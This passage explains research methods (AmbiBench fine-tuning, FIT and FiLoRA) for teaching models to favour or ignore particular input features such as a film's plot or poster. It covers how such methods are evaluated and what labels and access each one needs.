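One of the test datasets pairs film plots with posters, and the task is to predict the genre. Suppose a comedy has a dark poster typical of horror films. The target label is "comedy" when the training condition favours the plot and "horror" when it favours the poster. The training signal is therefore very similar to FIT's, although the mechanism is new.

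Chung and colleagues report consistent shifts towards the evidence that the instruction favours, including when an instruction combines several requests. They score accuracy against the original labels only, so a model that followed "focus on the poster" perfectly would lose marks on the comedy. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether FiLoRA works. They also examine the gates, the sensitivity of the predictions, and the effect of altering particular features of the input.

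The gates are the weakest of these measures. An optional term in the training objective pushes each gate in the intended direction, so when the researchers use that term, a gate that closes when instructed shows mainly that the training worked. The model may also still use the poster through its original weights, which remain in place, even when the poster's gate is at 0. Altering the input is a much better test. If the model ignores the poster, changing the poster's colours should not change the predicted genre.

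### What the training requires

All three methods require someone to decide in advance which features matter.

| Method | Features to identify in advance | Labels needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AmbiBench | Two features that vary in each training prompt | The label for the intended feature | A fine-tuning service, such as the one OpenAI offered for davinci |
| FIT | A core and a spurious feature for each dataset | The correct answer and the one the spurious feature suggests | Any means of fine-tuning the model |
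| FiLoRA | Fixed groups of evidence, such as meaning and appearance | The same two labels, and optionally the intended direction of each gate | The model's weights, because the method adds new parts |

This training needs labels for the spurious feature, which a normal dataset doesn't include. A dataset of films might record that a film is a comedy, but not that its poster looks like a horror film's. Features such as length or punctuation are easy to label, because a short program can label any number of texts. Labeling stereotypes and visual style takes human judgement or another model, and mistakes in those labels would teach the model the wrong connection between the feature and the answer.

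Fine-tuning is probably not worth the trouble for a user with one set of reviews to sort. Anyone who can label enough texts by length to fine-tune a model can instead put some of them in the prompt as separating examples. Training makes more sense for a developer whose users will name many different features and can't be expected to supply examples for each.
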